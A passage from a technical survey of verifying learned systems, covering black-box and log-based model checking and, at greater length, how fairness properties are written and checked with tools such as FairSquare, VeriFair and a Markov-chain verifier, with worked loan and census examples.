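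The result is a scheduler and a probability rather than a pass or fail. Shijubo and colleagues prove that the learned MDP eventually becomes equivalent to the system. The proof assumes that the system is a finite MDP in which the inputs and outputs so far always determine the current state, and that the random tests keep reaching every part of the system. The proof gives no error bound for any finite number of runs.

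An auditor can still obtain a one-sided guarantee by running the final scheduler on fresh samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, 5,000 runs are enough to estimate the crash probability under that scheduler to within 0.019 with 95 per cent confidence. The worst possible scheduler makes a crash at least that likely, so a high estimate is reliable evidence of a problem. However, ProbBBC may have missed a more harmful scheduler, so a low estimate is not reliable evidence of safety.

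Shijubo and colleagues tested ProbBBC on 24 properties of simulated systems for which the correct answers were known. The systems had between 35 and 471 states and included a slot machine, two communication protocols with random crashes, and a robot that sometimes slips as it crosses a grid. None contained a neural network. After 1.2 million to 15 million steps, depending on the system, ProbBBC's average result was within 2.5 per cent of the true maximum for every property.

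An earlier tool, ProbBlackReach, fell short by more than that on 11 of the 24. It uses AAlergia to learn from traces collected mostly by following its current best scheduler, so it can settle on a poor scheduler and never sample the alternatives. On the larger of two grids, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal in time was 0.671. ProbBBC averaged 0.672, slightly above the maximum because of sampling error, and ProbBlackReach averaged 0.068.

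Testing the scheduler on the real system was essential in some cases. For one version of the slot machine, the highest achievable probability of winning the main prize was 0.460, and the full method averaged 0.459. When the researchers removed the scheduler test and relied on random inputs to reveal errors, the average fell to 0.050. Random inputs rarely reached the states that mattered for the prize, whereas the scheduler chose inputs that led directly to them.

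### Verification from logs, and guarantees for whole systems

All of these loops need a system that the auditor can run, because an auditor cannot try out a counterexample on a log file. Wang, Sun and colleagues designed LAR ("learning, abstraction and refinement") for auditors who have only logs. It learns a probabilistic model over simplified states from recorded traces, then checks the model against a safety property. When the model checker reports a violation, LAR uses the logs to test whether the violation is real or a result of oversimplified states. If the states are too coarse, LAR refines them and learns a new model.

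LAR returns either a counterexample that has a bounded probability of being spurious or a learned model that satisfies the property. In the second case, the property holds for the system if the learned model is correct, but LAR does not establish that it is. LAR also assumes that the logs contain enough of the system's behaviour.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety-Critical Systems?*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components. They propose a two-step verification method that aims for a statistical rather than absolute guarantee.

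The cruise controller shows why a guarantee for a network alone is not enough. The network's pass at ε = 0.0001 means that, with high confidence, at most one random action sequence in 10,000 is a violation. In a car, the sequences would come from a driver responding to traffic. A violation that is rare among random sequences could be common on the road, and the pass does not measure how much harm it would do there. A guarantee for the whole car would need a distribution of driving situations and an account of how the network's errors affect the vehicle.

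| Architecture | Access needed | Learned model | Guarantee | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pipeline | Recorded traces, or a system to query | Automaton, Markov chain or MDP | Pass is PAC if the learner is; a fail may be spurious | Differences between the learned model and the system |
| Black-box checking (Pellen and colleagues) | Ability to run and reset a deterministic system | Automaton | Fail is certain; a pass means only that tests found no violation | Behaviour that the tests miss |
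| Property-directed verification (Khmelnitsky and colleagues) | The network's decisions on chosen sequences | Automaton that approximates the network | Fail is certain; pass is PAC | Random sequences that differ from real inputs |
| On-the-fly checking (Mayr and colleagues) | The network's decisions on chosen sequences | Automaton of the violations only | Fail is certain; pass is PAC | Random sequences that could hardly ever reveal a violation |
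| ProbBBC (Shijubo and colleagues) | Ability to run and reset a system whose outputs reveal enough about its state | MDP | Correct in the limit; no bound for a finite number of runs | A more harmful scheduler that the search misses |
| LAR (Wang, Sun and colleagues) | Logs only | Probabilistic model over simplified states | Counterexample has a bounded chance of being spurious; a pass depends on the learned model being correct | Behaviour missing from the logs |

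## How is fairness written as a property that can be checked?

Every verifier described so far needs a property already written as a formula. Writing the formula is easy for a rule such as "no braking before acceleration". For fairness, researchers have proposed several formulas, and the same decisions can satisfy one and violate another.

### Comparing groups

Most definitions start from a protected feature, an attribute such as gender, age or race on which decisions should not depend. Demographic parity requires that the groups receive the favourable outcome at nearly equal rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates of two groups, and p₁ is the higher, an auditor can write this as a difference or as a ratio:

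p₁ − p₂ ≤ ε

p₂ / p₁ ≥ 1 − c

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) takes the ratio form from the "80% rule", a legal guideline for avoiding discrimination in hiring, which sets c at 0.2. The names of the two forms vary between papers. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) calls the difference form "statistical parity" and the ratio form "disparate impact".

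The table gives invented decisions by a lender that offers two kinds of loan.

| Loan | Group | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Would repay and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 400 | 250 | 300 | 225 |
| Standard | 2 | 400 | 200 | 240 | 180 |
| Large | 1 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Large | 2 | 400 | 8 | 100 | 8 |

For standard loans the approval rates are 0.625 and 0.5, as in the earlier loan chain. The difference is 0.125 and the ratio is exactly 0.8. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the lender fails the difference test and just passes the ratio test.

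Large loans give the opposite result. The approval rates are 0.05 and 0.02, so the difference is 0.03 and the lender passes the difference test. But the ratio is 0.4, half of what the 80% rule requires, and applicants from group 1 are two and a half times as likely to get the loan. The difference test is close to useless when approvals are this rare, because no pattern of decisions could produce a large difference.

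The ratio has its own weakness because it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If the auditor counts rejections instead of approvals, the rates for large loans are 0.95 and 0.98, and their ratio of 0.97 looks excellent. The difference is 0.03 either way. An auditor who uses the ratio must therefore state which outcome counts as favourable.

Equality of opportunity compares only people who deserve the favourable outcome, in this case applicants who would repay:

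P(approved | would repay, group 2) / P(approved | would repay, group 1) ≥ 1 − c

For standard loans both probabilities are 0.75 (225 of 300 and 180 of 240), so the lender satisfies this definition even though its overall approval rates differ between the groups. For large loans they are 0.20 and 0.08, and the lender fails. Equalised odds is a stricter definition that also compares approval rates among applicants who would not repay. For standard loans, the lender approves 25 of 100 such applicants in group 1 and 20 of 160 in group 2, a gap of 0.125 in approval rates.

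To check either of these definitions, the auditor needs true labels as well as decisions, but a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The lender observes repayment only for applicants it approved, so the probability of approval among known repayers is 1 in both groups. The auditor has to get the missing labels another way, such as from an experiment in which the lender approves some applicants at random, or from a statistical model of repayment, which has errors of its own.

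### From a rate to a reachability probability

In a Markov chain, a group's rate of favourable decisions can be written as a reachability probability. The chain begins in a start state and moves to "group 1" or "group 2" with probabilities equal to the groups' shares of applicants. Each group state leads, through any intermediate steps, to "approved" or "rejected". The query P=? [F approved], evaluated at the state "group 2", gives that group's approval rate. For a classifier that decides in a single step, this is the share of the group that it approves.

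The intermediate states must also record the group. Otherwise, discrimination may not show up in the chain, as in the earlier example of a network that approved all of one group and none of the other.

A single PCTL formula cannot express demographic parity. A formula such as P≥0.5 [F approved] compares one probability with a number fixed in advance, whereas demographic parity compares two unknown probabilities. An auditor could require an approval probability of at most 0.6 for group 1 and at least 0.5 for group 2. This would rule out a lead of more than 0.1 for group 1, but it would also fail a lender that approves 70 per cent of both groups. The practical solution is to compute the two probabilities with separate queries and compare them outside the logic.

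If each rate is within 0.02 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, the difference between them is within 0.04 with at least 90 per cent confidence, because the errors and the chances of failure add up. A guarantee for a whole learned chain, such as the one Bazille and colleagues prove for CTL, covers both queries at once, so its chance of failure counts only once.

Ratios are more sensitive to errors in the rates. With an error of up to 0.01 in each rate, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83 for standard loans and from 0.17 to 0.75 for large loans.

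### Why individual fairness needs two runs

Demographic parity can hold even when every decision depends on gender. Suppose a lender approves only men with high incomes and women with low incomes, and half of each group has a high income. Both groups have an approval rate of 0.5, yet changing the gender on any application would reverse the decision.

Individual fairness addresses such cases by requiring similar people to receive similar outcomes. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, write one version as

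P(r₁ = r₂ | v₁ ~ v₂) > 1 − ε

Here v₁ and v₂ are two similar applicants, and r₁ and r₂ are the decisions they receive. The user has to define "similar". One strict definition requires the two applications to be identical except for the protected feature.

Violating this property takes at least two runs, because a violation is a pair of inconsistent decisions. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank deciding on loans. Refuting the rule that a person who was denied a loan should still be denied it if their income falls requires two runs, while one run can refute the rule that a person with no income should be denied a loan. In the paper's tests, a neural network and a decision tree trained on German credit data each violated six of ten properties that compare runs.

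A standard way to check a two-run property is self-composition, which treats two copies of the system running side by side as one larger system. Each state of the larger system is a pair of original states, so the three-state loan chain becomes a nine-state chain. The pairs in which one copy has approved and the other has rejected form the set "disagree", and P=? [F disagree] is an ordinary reachability query.

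If the system makes random choices, two independent copies can disagree even on the same application. For example, if each approves it with probability 0.625, they disagree 47 per cent of the time. The auditor can therefore give both copies the same random numbers, as Christakis and colleagues do when they test a simulated moon lander, or compare approval probabilities instead of single decisions.

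A chain learned from single runs cannot replace the paired system, so the auditor has to collect the runs in pairs. If the chain's states record only gender and outcome, the lender that reverses its income rule for women produces the same chain as one that ignores gender.

Bastani and colleagues suggest another version, which requires that, with high probability, the outcomes of two people drawn at random differ no more than the people themselves do. This is easy to check by sampling but may be a weak test, because two people drawn at random usually differ in many ways, and the condition then allows them any outcomes.

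### Who is in the population?

An approval rate depends on who applies, so fairness verification uses a population model, which is a probability distribution over inputs. This model is the specification of the data that Wing calls for. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes it as a small program that generates random people, with more common combinations of features appearing more often.

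The main example in *FairSquare* shows how much depends on this program. The population model draws each job applicant's college rank, where lower is better, from a bell curve with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and their years of experience from one with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. It then adds 5 to the college rank of every minority applicant. The hiring program, which never reads the applicant's ethnicity, accepts anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5.

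With these distributions, the program hires about 19 per cent of majority applicants and 9 per cent of minority applicants. The ratio is 0.48, far below the 0.9 that Albarghouthi and colleagues require in this example. The whole gap comes from the line that adds 5 to the college rank. The program would still fail if the true disadvantage were one rank (a ratio of 0.88), but it would pass if the disadvantage were half a rank (0.94).

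Bastani and colleagues' benchmark results show this effect in classifiers trained on real data. They checked 13 classifiers under three population models. In the first, all features were independent, and every classifier passed. In the other two, some features depended on others, and the same seven classifiers failed both times. A classifier that does not read the protected feature always passes under the first model, because the features it does read are unrelated to the person's group. Passing under an independence assumption is therefore almost no evidence of fairness.

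Analysts usually fit the population model to data, which adds an error that the verifier does not report. If the data contain 1,000 real applicants from each group, an approval rate estimated from them is uncertain by about 0.04 at 95 per cent confidence. An analyst can fit a model to these people and measure the model's approval rate very precisely by drawing a million synthetic applicants from it, but this does not reduce the uncertainty about real applicants. The population may also change after the audit, for example if the lender starts to advertise in a different city.

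### FairSquare: integrating over the population

Albarghouthi and colleagues' tool FairSquare computes the approval rates without sampling or learning. It needs the text of the population model and the decision program, which it translates into one formula about real numbers. In the hiring example, the formula for "majority applicant and hired" describes a region in a space whose three axes are ethnicity (represented as a number), college rank and experience. The probability of the event is the volume of that region, weighted by the bell curves.

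The region has a slanted side, which makes the integral hard to compute directly. A box with straight sides is easy, because its weight is the product of one probability for each axis. FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes:

1. A constraint solver finds a box that lies entirely inside the region.
2. FairSquare computes the weight of the box and adds it to a running total.
3. It adds a constraint that forbids any overlap with boxes already found, and returns to the first step.

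The running total is always a lower bound on the probability. Filling the outside of the region in the same way gives an upper bound. FairSquare combines the bounds for the different probabilities into bounds on the ratio, and stops when the whole interval lies above or below the threshold. Its verdict is certain to be correct for the population model, whereas any method based on samples has some chance of error.

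Albarghouthi and colleagues also repaired the hiring program by multiplying experience by five, and FairSquare then proved that the ratio exceeds 0.9. Under the example's distributions, the repaired program would hire about 87 per cent of majority applicants and 82 per cent of minority applicants. The repair passes the ratio test even though much of the improvement comes from hiring so many applicants, which an employer with few vacancies could not do.

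The method's main weakness is speed. The solver has to analyse the inside of the classifier, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of features. FairSquare also cannot handle loops without a fixed limit, which excludes recurrent networks that take inputs of any length.

### VeriFair: sampling until the answer is clear

VeriFair, by Bastani and colleagues, only needs to be able to run the classifier and the population model. It samples people from each group and records the decisions until it can give a verdict with a failure probability of at most Δ, which the user chooses.

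Because VeriFair looks at the data after every draw, Bastani and colleagues replace the Hoeffding interval with an *adaptive concentration inequality*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate when sampling stops is within

ε(δ, n) = √( (0.6 · ln(1 + ln n / ln 1.1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n )

of the true rate, where n is the number of samples at that moment. The first term is the price of repeated looks, and it grows extremely slowly. For 18,445 samples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.018, compared with 0.010 for Hoeffding's inequality at a sample size fixed in advance. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the figures are 0.031 and 0.025, so the relative cost of stopping freely is much smaller when the user demands very high confidence.

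VeriFair then carries these errors through the arithmetic of the fairness formula. Suppose X has estimate E with error ε, and Y has estimate F with error φ. For positive estimates, the rules are:

| Expression | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant c | c | 0 |
| X + Y | E + F | ε + φ |
| −X | −E | ε |
| X · Y | E · F | E · φ + F · ε + ε · φ |
| 1 / X | 1 / E | ε / (E · (E − ε)), provided that E > ε |

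When two expressions are combined, their failure probabilities add up. Demographic parity contains two unknown rates, so VeriFair allows a failure probability of Δ/2 for each.

In the last step, VeriFair rewrites the ratio test as p₂/p₁ − (1 − c) ≥ 0 and applies the rules to the left-hand side. If the estimate minus its error is at least zero, the verdict is "fair". If the estimate plus its error is below zero, the verdict is "unfair". Otherwise VeriFair draws more samples. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 16* (2024) treats the undecided case as a third truth value, "uncertain". It presents this as the benefit of verification over reporting only the estimated ratio, because an auditor with too few samples learns that the question is still open.

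For large loans in the earlier table, with true rates of 0.05 and 0.02, the rules give an "unfair" verdict at the 80% threshold once the error in each rate falls to 0.0111. If the estimates are close to the true rates, this takes about 54,000 applicants from each group for a failure probability Δ of 0.05. Reducing Δ by a factor of 500 million, to 10⁻¹⁰, raises the number to about 145,000, which is less than three times as many.

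The ratio for standard loans is exactly 0.8, so no error bound, however small, can separate it from the threshold, and VeriFair would most likely sample forever. Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair stops with probability 1 except when a quantity in the formula lies exactly on its threshold or the formula divides by zero. FairSquare has the same problem. Wald's sequential test avoids it only because the user specifies an indifference region, and it tests a single probability, not a ratio of two.

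#### Comparison with FairSquare

Bastani and colleagues ran both tools on FairSquare's benchmark of 39 problems, which pairs each of the 13 classifiers with each of the three population models described earlier. The classifiers were decision trees with up to 44 nodes, support vector machines (which separate two classes with a boundary), and neural networks with at most two hidden units. The required ratio was 0.85, Δ was 10⁻¹⁰, and each tool had 900 seconds per problem.

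VeriFair solved all 39 problems, each within 191 seconds, and was faster than FairSquare on 30. FairSquare ran out of time on four, and the two tools agreed on the other 35. FairSquare was faster mainly under the population model with independent features, where its integrals are simplest. VeriFair's time depends largely on how fast the programs run. Rewriting its slowest problem in a faster programming language cut the time from 190 seconds to 0.58.

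VeriFair used from about 5,000 to more than 500,000 samples per problem. It had to generate roughly five times as many people, because it discards everyone who does not meet the conditions in the formula. The extra computation would become a serious problem if those conditions required membership of a small minority or a rare qualification.

Bastani and colleagues also checked a causal definition of fairness on the largest classifier of each kind. This definition allows gender to affect the outcome through education but not in other ways, so the population model gives each woman the education she would have had as a man. All three classifiers passed, although two of them had failed demographic parity under the same population model. The two tests are not directly comparable because the causal test uses a difference and demographic parity uses a ratio.

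#### A network with millions of parameters

The second experiment used a recurrent network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. The property was equality of opportunity, which here means that the network should recognise dogs drawn outside the United States nearly as often as dogs drawn inside it. Two other networks, one for each group, generated the sketches. They were trained only on drawings of dogs, so the true labels were known. Together the networks had about 16 million parameters, while the largest neural network in FairSquare's benchmark had 37 parameters, including its population model.

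VeriFair needed 14,000 samples and five minutes for Δ = 10⁻⁵, and 28,000 samples and about ten minutes for Δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The network recognised foreign dogs about 0.59 times as often as American ones, well below the required 0.85. The running time rose steeply as the threshold approached 0.59. VeriFair took 84 hours at a threshold of 0.60 and had not finished after 96 hours at 0.59.

The failure probability of one in ten billion accounts only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Neural networks generated the sketches, so part of the gap might arise because one network draws less recognisable dogs than the other. The experiment cannot separate this effect from unfairness in the classifier.

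For a classifier that decides in one step, a learned Markov chain would only reproduce the approval rate that VeriFair measures. However, Bastani and colleagues say that properties other than fairness may need temporal operators, which VeriFair's formulas lack.

### Searching for groups, learned populations and shares of unfair inputs

**Justicia** finds the worst-treated group without the user having to specify which group to check. Three races and two sexes already make six combined groups, and each further attribute multiplies that number. Ghosh and colleagues translate the classifier into a Boolean formula and pass it to a solver for *stochastic satisfiability*. They give ordinary features a random quantifier, which averages over their possible values. Protected features can have an existential quantifier, which picks the values with the highest probability of a favourable outcome, or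 a universal quantifier, which picks those with the lowest.

In the main example of *Justicia*, a decision tree awards health insurance using only fitness and income. It selects 72 per cent of people under 40 and 18 per cent of older people, a ratio of 0.25. Ghosh and colleagues write that VeriFair cannot handle combined groups. That claim seems too strong, because Bastani and colleagues show how to join one ratio test per subgroup with "and". VeriFair's user has to list the subgroups, while Justicia's solver searches over them. But Justicia needs a classifier that can be written as a Boolean formula, with continuous features such as income converted into yes-or-no questions.

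**Weighted model integration** computes probabilities from a formula that combines logic and arithmetic, and a weight for how likely each point is. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, use it to check that an output condition holds with probability at least k when an input condition holds. The same encoding covers group fairness, robustness to noise, monotonicity (for example, that a higher income never lowers the chance of a loan) and the agreement of two classifiers. The population model can itself be learned, such as a tree that estimates how common each kind of person is. VeriFair can also draw samples from a learned population model, but weighted model integration can use the model's structure and does not need to sample. Morettin and colleagues state that the method does not yet scale to large systems. They consider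 only one-step decisions and regard probabilistic model checking as the traditional tool for sequential ones.

**Quantitative verification of tree ensembles** measures how widespread individual unfairness is. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees and is often used for tabular data, such as loan records. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) compute the share of inputs for which the decision could be reversed by changing the protected feature and making small changes to other features. The user can restrict the measurement to decisions that the ensemble makes with high confidence.

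This share is hard to estimate by running pairs of inputs. Because of the word "some", an applicant counts as unfairly treated if even one of many slightly different applications gets a different answer, and a randomly chosen one usually won't. Zhao and colleagues instead use the structure of the ensemble, which divides all possible inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same answer. Their tool, BoxQTE, compares pairs of boxes and reports lower and upper bounds on the share that tighten as it runs. On ensembles of 50 small trees trained on five datasets, it found the exact share within the ten-minute limit in all 25 settings, taking 131 seconds on average. The best of three versions of an earlier approach found the exact share in nine settings.

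Changing age alone could reverse the decision for about 8 per cent of inputs to a model of a bank's marketing campaign, but for only 0.04 per cent of inputs to a credit model. Four testing tools found at most 1,930 such inputs for the credit model in an hour, while BoxQTE produced almost a million in 32 seconds because it had already located the regions that contain them.

These percentages give equal weight to every possible combination of features, including ones that no real person has. BoxQTE therefore needs no population model, but its 8 per cent does not mean that 8 per cent of the bank's customers could have received a different answer at another age. The number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

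## How well does a learned Markov chain verify the fairness of a neural network?

VeriFair estimates approval rates by sampling, and FairSquare computes them from the text of the program. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) instead learn a Markov chain from samples and compute the rates from the chain. They expected the chain to allow analysis of runs with no time limit, help locate the neurons behind an unfair result, and provide readable evidence when a network is fair. Their tool also tries to repair networks that fail the check.

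### From census records to a Markov chain

The main example is a six-layer network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, trained on the Census Income dataset, which has about 32,000 training records with 13 features each. The fairness requirement is the difference form of demographic parity, under which the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income may differ by at most 0.1. If a protected feature has more than two groups, the limit applies to every pair.

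The user fixes the states in advance. A fairness check needs only a start state, one state for each group and one for each prediction, so a check for gender needs five. To find the cause of an unfair result, the user adds states for other input features and for hidden neurons, whose values the tool sorts into a few bins or clusters.

The tool then generates random people by drawing each feature independently and uniformly from its range. It runs the network on each person and records a trace such as "start, man, over $50,000". The probability of each transition is its observed frequency. Sampling continues until every state p has at least H(n) visits, where

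H(n) = (2/ε²) · ln(2m/δ) · [¼ − (max |½ − nₚq/nₚ| − ⅔ε)²]

Here m is the number of states, nₚ the number of visits to p, and nₚq the number of moves from p to q. The maximum is over all states q. This is the stopping rule of Bazille and colleagues, with the failure probability δ divided among the states.

In the learned chain, the start state leads to "man" and "woman" with probabilities close to a half. A high-income prediction follows with probability 0.8796 for men and 0.8483 for women. The tool computes each of these two figures with one reachability query. The difference is 0.0313, so the network passes at a threshold of 0.1. Sun and colleagues note that it would fail at 0.02, a threshold they consider too strict for practical use.

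To estimate the difference between the two rates to within 0.01 with 90 per cent confidence, the tool sets ε to 0.005 and δ to 1 − √0.9, or about 0.05, because the errors in the two rates add up. The proof gives a failure probability of 2δ − δ² for the difference, which assumes that the two errors are independent. Without that assumption, the probability would be at most 2δ, which is only slightly larger.

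### Eight checks and one failure

Sun and colleagues tested four networks. Besides the census network, they trained one on German Credit (1,000 people rated as good or bad credit risks) and one on Bank Marketing (45,000 clients who may or may not open a term deposit). The fourth was a small recurrent network with eight memory cells, trained on the Jigsaw dataset of 313,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones. Random words would not form sensible comments, so for this network the tool took comments from the training data and replaced a random word with a synonym.

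| Network | Protected feature | Groups | Traces | Largest difference | Verdict at 0.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Race | 5 | 12,500 | 0.0588 | Pass | 4.13 s |
| Census | Age | 9 | 23,500 | 0.0498 | Pass | 6.31 s |
| Census | Gender | 2 | 2,850 | 0.0313 | Pass | 0.98 s |
| German Credit | Age | 8 | 22,750 | 0.1683 | Fail | 6.72 s |
| German Credit | Gender | 2 | 2,850 | 0.0274 | Pass | 1.01 s |
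| Bank Marketing | Age | 9 | 27,200 | 0.0156 | Pass | 6.33 s |
| Jigsaw | Religion | 7 | 35,250 | 0.0756 | Pass | 29.6 min |
| Jigsaw | Race | 4 | 30,550 | 0.0007 | Pass | 27.3 min |

The Jigsaw checks were much slower because the tool had to look up synonyms, most comments mention no religion or race, and the recurrent network takes longer to run.

### How many samples the census verdict needs

For the census check by gender, ε is 0.005, δ is 0.05 and m is 5, so the part of H(n) in front of the bracket is 80,000 × ln 200, or about 424,000. About half of all traces go from the start state to each gender, which makes the bracket almost exactly ¼. The start state needs about 106,000 visits, and each trace visits it once, so the check needs at least that many traces. The state "woman" needs about 55,500 visits, and since half of the generated people are women, this takes about 111,000 traces,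 whereas Sun and colleagues used 2,850.

The "max" in the formula probably explains the gap. It selects the transition whose frequency is furthest from ½, which is the easiest to estimate, whereas a valid bound has to use the transition closest to ½. Some transitions, such as a move from "woman" to "man", never occur, and their frequency of 0 is as far from ½ as possible. With that value, the formula requires only 1,408 visits per state, or about 2,820 traces for two groups. This is very close to the reported figure, and it would explain why the gender check on German Credit, a different network, also used exactly 2,850 traces. The feed-forward checks with more groups used larger samples, but these still averaged only about 2,500 to 3,000 people per group.

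H(n) is a conservative bound, but less conservative methods would also need far more data. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion requires about 20,000 women to measure a rate of 0.85 to within 0.005, which means generating about 40,000 people.

Solving the formula for ε shows that 2,850 traces can estimate each rate to within about 0.03, six times the stated error. The difference of 0.0313 could then be off by about 0.063, so the true difference could be anything from zero to 0.094. The data therefore still support the pass at 0.1, though narrowly, but not the failure at 0.02, because the true difference could be on either side of that threshold. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.006 to 0.056 and leads to the same two conclusions.

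Other verdicts had less room for error. For Jigsaw and religion, an error of 0.0122 in each of two rates could move the difference from 0.0756 to the threshold. For German Credit and age, if the 22,750 people were spread evenly over eight groups, all eight rates would be within 0.032 of their true values with 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The true difference would then be at least 0.104, so the network would still narrowly fail.

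Reporting the largest of many differences also exaggerates unfairness. If a network predicted a high income for 85 per cent of people at every age, the largest difference between nine age groups of 2,600 people each would still be about 0.02 by chance.

### What the chain adds to counting

In the census check, the only states are the start, the groups and the outcomes, so model checking just returns the observed frequencies, such as 0.8796 for men.

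In the conference version of the paper, Sun and colleagues compared their tool with statistical model checking on the same number of samples. The two methods gave the same verdict in all eight checks, and statistical model checking was slightly faster each time. They report an average overhead of about 2.4 per cent for building the chains, but this figure mainly reflects the slow Jigsaw checks. For the six checks of feed-forward networks, the overhead averaged about 22 per cent but was never more than about 0.3 seconds.

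They also compared their tool with FairSquare and VeriFair. FairSquare reached the 900-second time limit on all six feed-forward checks. VeriFair finished each check in 2 to 245 seconds, while the new tool took less than a second for each. On average, VeriFair took 62 times as long as the new tool.

The chain cannot explain this speed, because sampling without a chain was faster still. The number of samples is a more likely explanation. Bastani and colleagues mostly ran VeriFair with a failure probability of one in ten billion. Sun and colleagues accept one in ten, and their tool stops sampling too early to meet even that limit. Sun and colleagues say they kept VeriFair's default settings but do not say what failure probability those settings allow.

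Neither of the older tools produced a result for Jigsaw. FairSquare cannot handle recurrent networks, and Sun and colleagues write that VeriFair does not support text classifiers, although this is a limit of VeriFair's implementation, not its method.

#### Why German Credit both fails and passes

In the comparison with the other tools, the German Credit network passes the check on age, the only check it had failed before. The original check compared eight age groups and used the largest difference between any two. For the comparison, Sun and colleagues merged the ages into two groups, because FairSquare and VeriFair compare two groups at a time. Those two tools also used a different criterion, requiring a ratio of 0.85 or more. Sun and colleagues do not say which criterion their own tool used in this comparison.

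A made-up example shows how merging age groups can change the verdict. Suppose the rate of good credit ratings rises evenly with age, from 0.70 in the youngest of eight groups to 0.868 in the oldest. The largest difference is 0.168, which clearly fails the test. The four younger groups average 0.736 and the four older ones 0.832, so after merging the difference is 0.096 and the ratio is 0.88. The network now passes both tests, although it treats the youngest and oldest applicants as before.

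#### A chain with hidden states

The chain could add more when it includes the network's internal states. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the Jigsaw network, for which they sort the values of one memory cell into two clusters, h₁ and h₂. The chain can stay in a cluster or move between the two any number of times before it reaches "toxic" or "non-toxic". Using the rounded probabilities in their diagram, the chances x₁ and x₂ of eventually reaching "toxic" from h₁ and h₂ satisfy

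x₁ = 0.67x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.0086

x₂ = 0.01x₁ + 0.96x₂ + 0.0002

The solution gives a probability of reaching "toxic" of about 0.027 from h₁ and 0.012 from h₂. Sun and colleagues report a probability of a toxic rating of 0.0263 for comments that mention white people, which enter h₁, and 0.0112 for comments in the group "others", which enter h₂. The probability is higher for comments that mention Black people, at 0.0362, because about one in a hundred of them goes straight to "toxic" and the rest enter h₁.

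This network would easily pass at a threshold of 0.1, although it is more than three times as likely to classify a comment as toxic when the comment mentions Black people as when it belongs to "others". A difference test is weak when the outcome is rare, as with the large loans in the earlier example.

The chain's result is also doubtful. Once a comment is in h₁, the chain no longer records which group it mentions, so the merging error described earlier can occur. The largest difference in this chain is 0.025, but the earlier check of race on Jigsaw, which used no hidden states, gave 0.0007 with four groups instead of three. Combining groups can reduce the largest difference but cannot increase it. The two results therefore cannot both be right if they describe the same network on the same kind of comments and "others" combines two of the four groups.

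This example also does not need a method for unbounded runs, because the comments average 80 words and the network gives a single rating at the end of each one. An auditor can count those ratings directly.

#### A guarantee that claims too much

Sun and colleagues state that their sample size guarantees accurate answers for every CTL property. They take the result from Bazille and colleagues but remove two of its parts.

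The main purpose of the factor that raises the required number of visits for slow chains is to allow for errors that build up over many steps. Sun and colleagues set it to 1, on the grounds that it only corrects for Laplace smoothing, which they don't use. Removing it does no harm in the census check, where each answer depends on a single transition. But in the Jigsaw chain, a run in h₂ has only about a 0.02 chance of reaching a verdict at each step, so the original theorem would require at least 2,000 times as many visits to each state.

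The other missing part is the smoothing itself, which keeps rare transitions in the chain. Suppose a network predicts a low income for one woman in 10,000 and for no men. There is an 87 per cent chance that a sample with 1,425 women contains no such prediction. The learned chain would then have no transition from "woman" to "low income". An auditor might want to know the probability that a run enters a state from which a low-income prediction can come next. The true probability is 0.5, because half of the generated people are women, but the learned chain would give 0.

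### The people in the sample

The network predicts a high income for about 86 per cent of the generated people, but about 24 per cent of people in the Census Income dataset have a high income. The network is 88 per cent accurate, so if that figure applies to the same data, it can predict a high income for at most about 36 per cent of the real people. The fairness check therefore used a population for which the network predicts high incomes far more often than it does for the people it was trained on.

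Uniform sampling probably causes most of this difference, because it makes extreme values as common as ordinary ones. Most people in the dataset report no capital gain, for example, but the generated people are as likely to have a very large gain as none.

Independent sampling also removes the connection between gender and the other features, so in this population the network can treat men and women differently on average only if it uses gender directly. It could discriminate through occupation, working hours or marital status without affecting the result. In the dataset, about 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women have high incomes. A network whose predictions reproduced those shares would have a difference of 0.2 and fail.

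The tool can sample from a realistic population if the user supplies one, so this is a weakness of the experiments, not the method. Still, the seven passes are little evidence of how the networks would treat real people.

### Finding the neurons responsible

If a network fails, the tool learns a larger chain that includes other features and hidden neurons, and gives each of these a sensitivity score. For a neuron I whose values fall into the clusters I₁, I₂ and so on, the score is

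sensitivity(I) = Σᵢ reach(start, Iᵢ) · reach(Iᵢ, l) · max [reach(f, Iᵢ) − reach(g, Iᵢ)]

Here reach(s, t) is the probability of reaching t from s, l is the outcome of interest, and the maximum runs over all pairs of groups f and g. A cluster adds more to the score if many people reach it, if it often leads to the outcome, and if some groups reach it more often than others.

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women fall into a neuron's first cluster. Everyone else falls into the second. The network approves 90 per cent of people in the first cluster and 30 per cent in the second. The score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. The chain's approval rates are 0.66 for men and 0.54 for women, so the difference is also 0.12.

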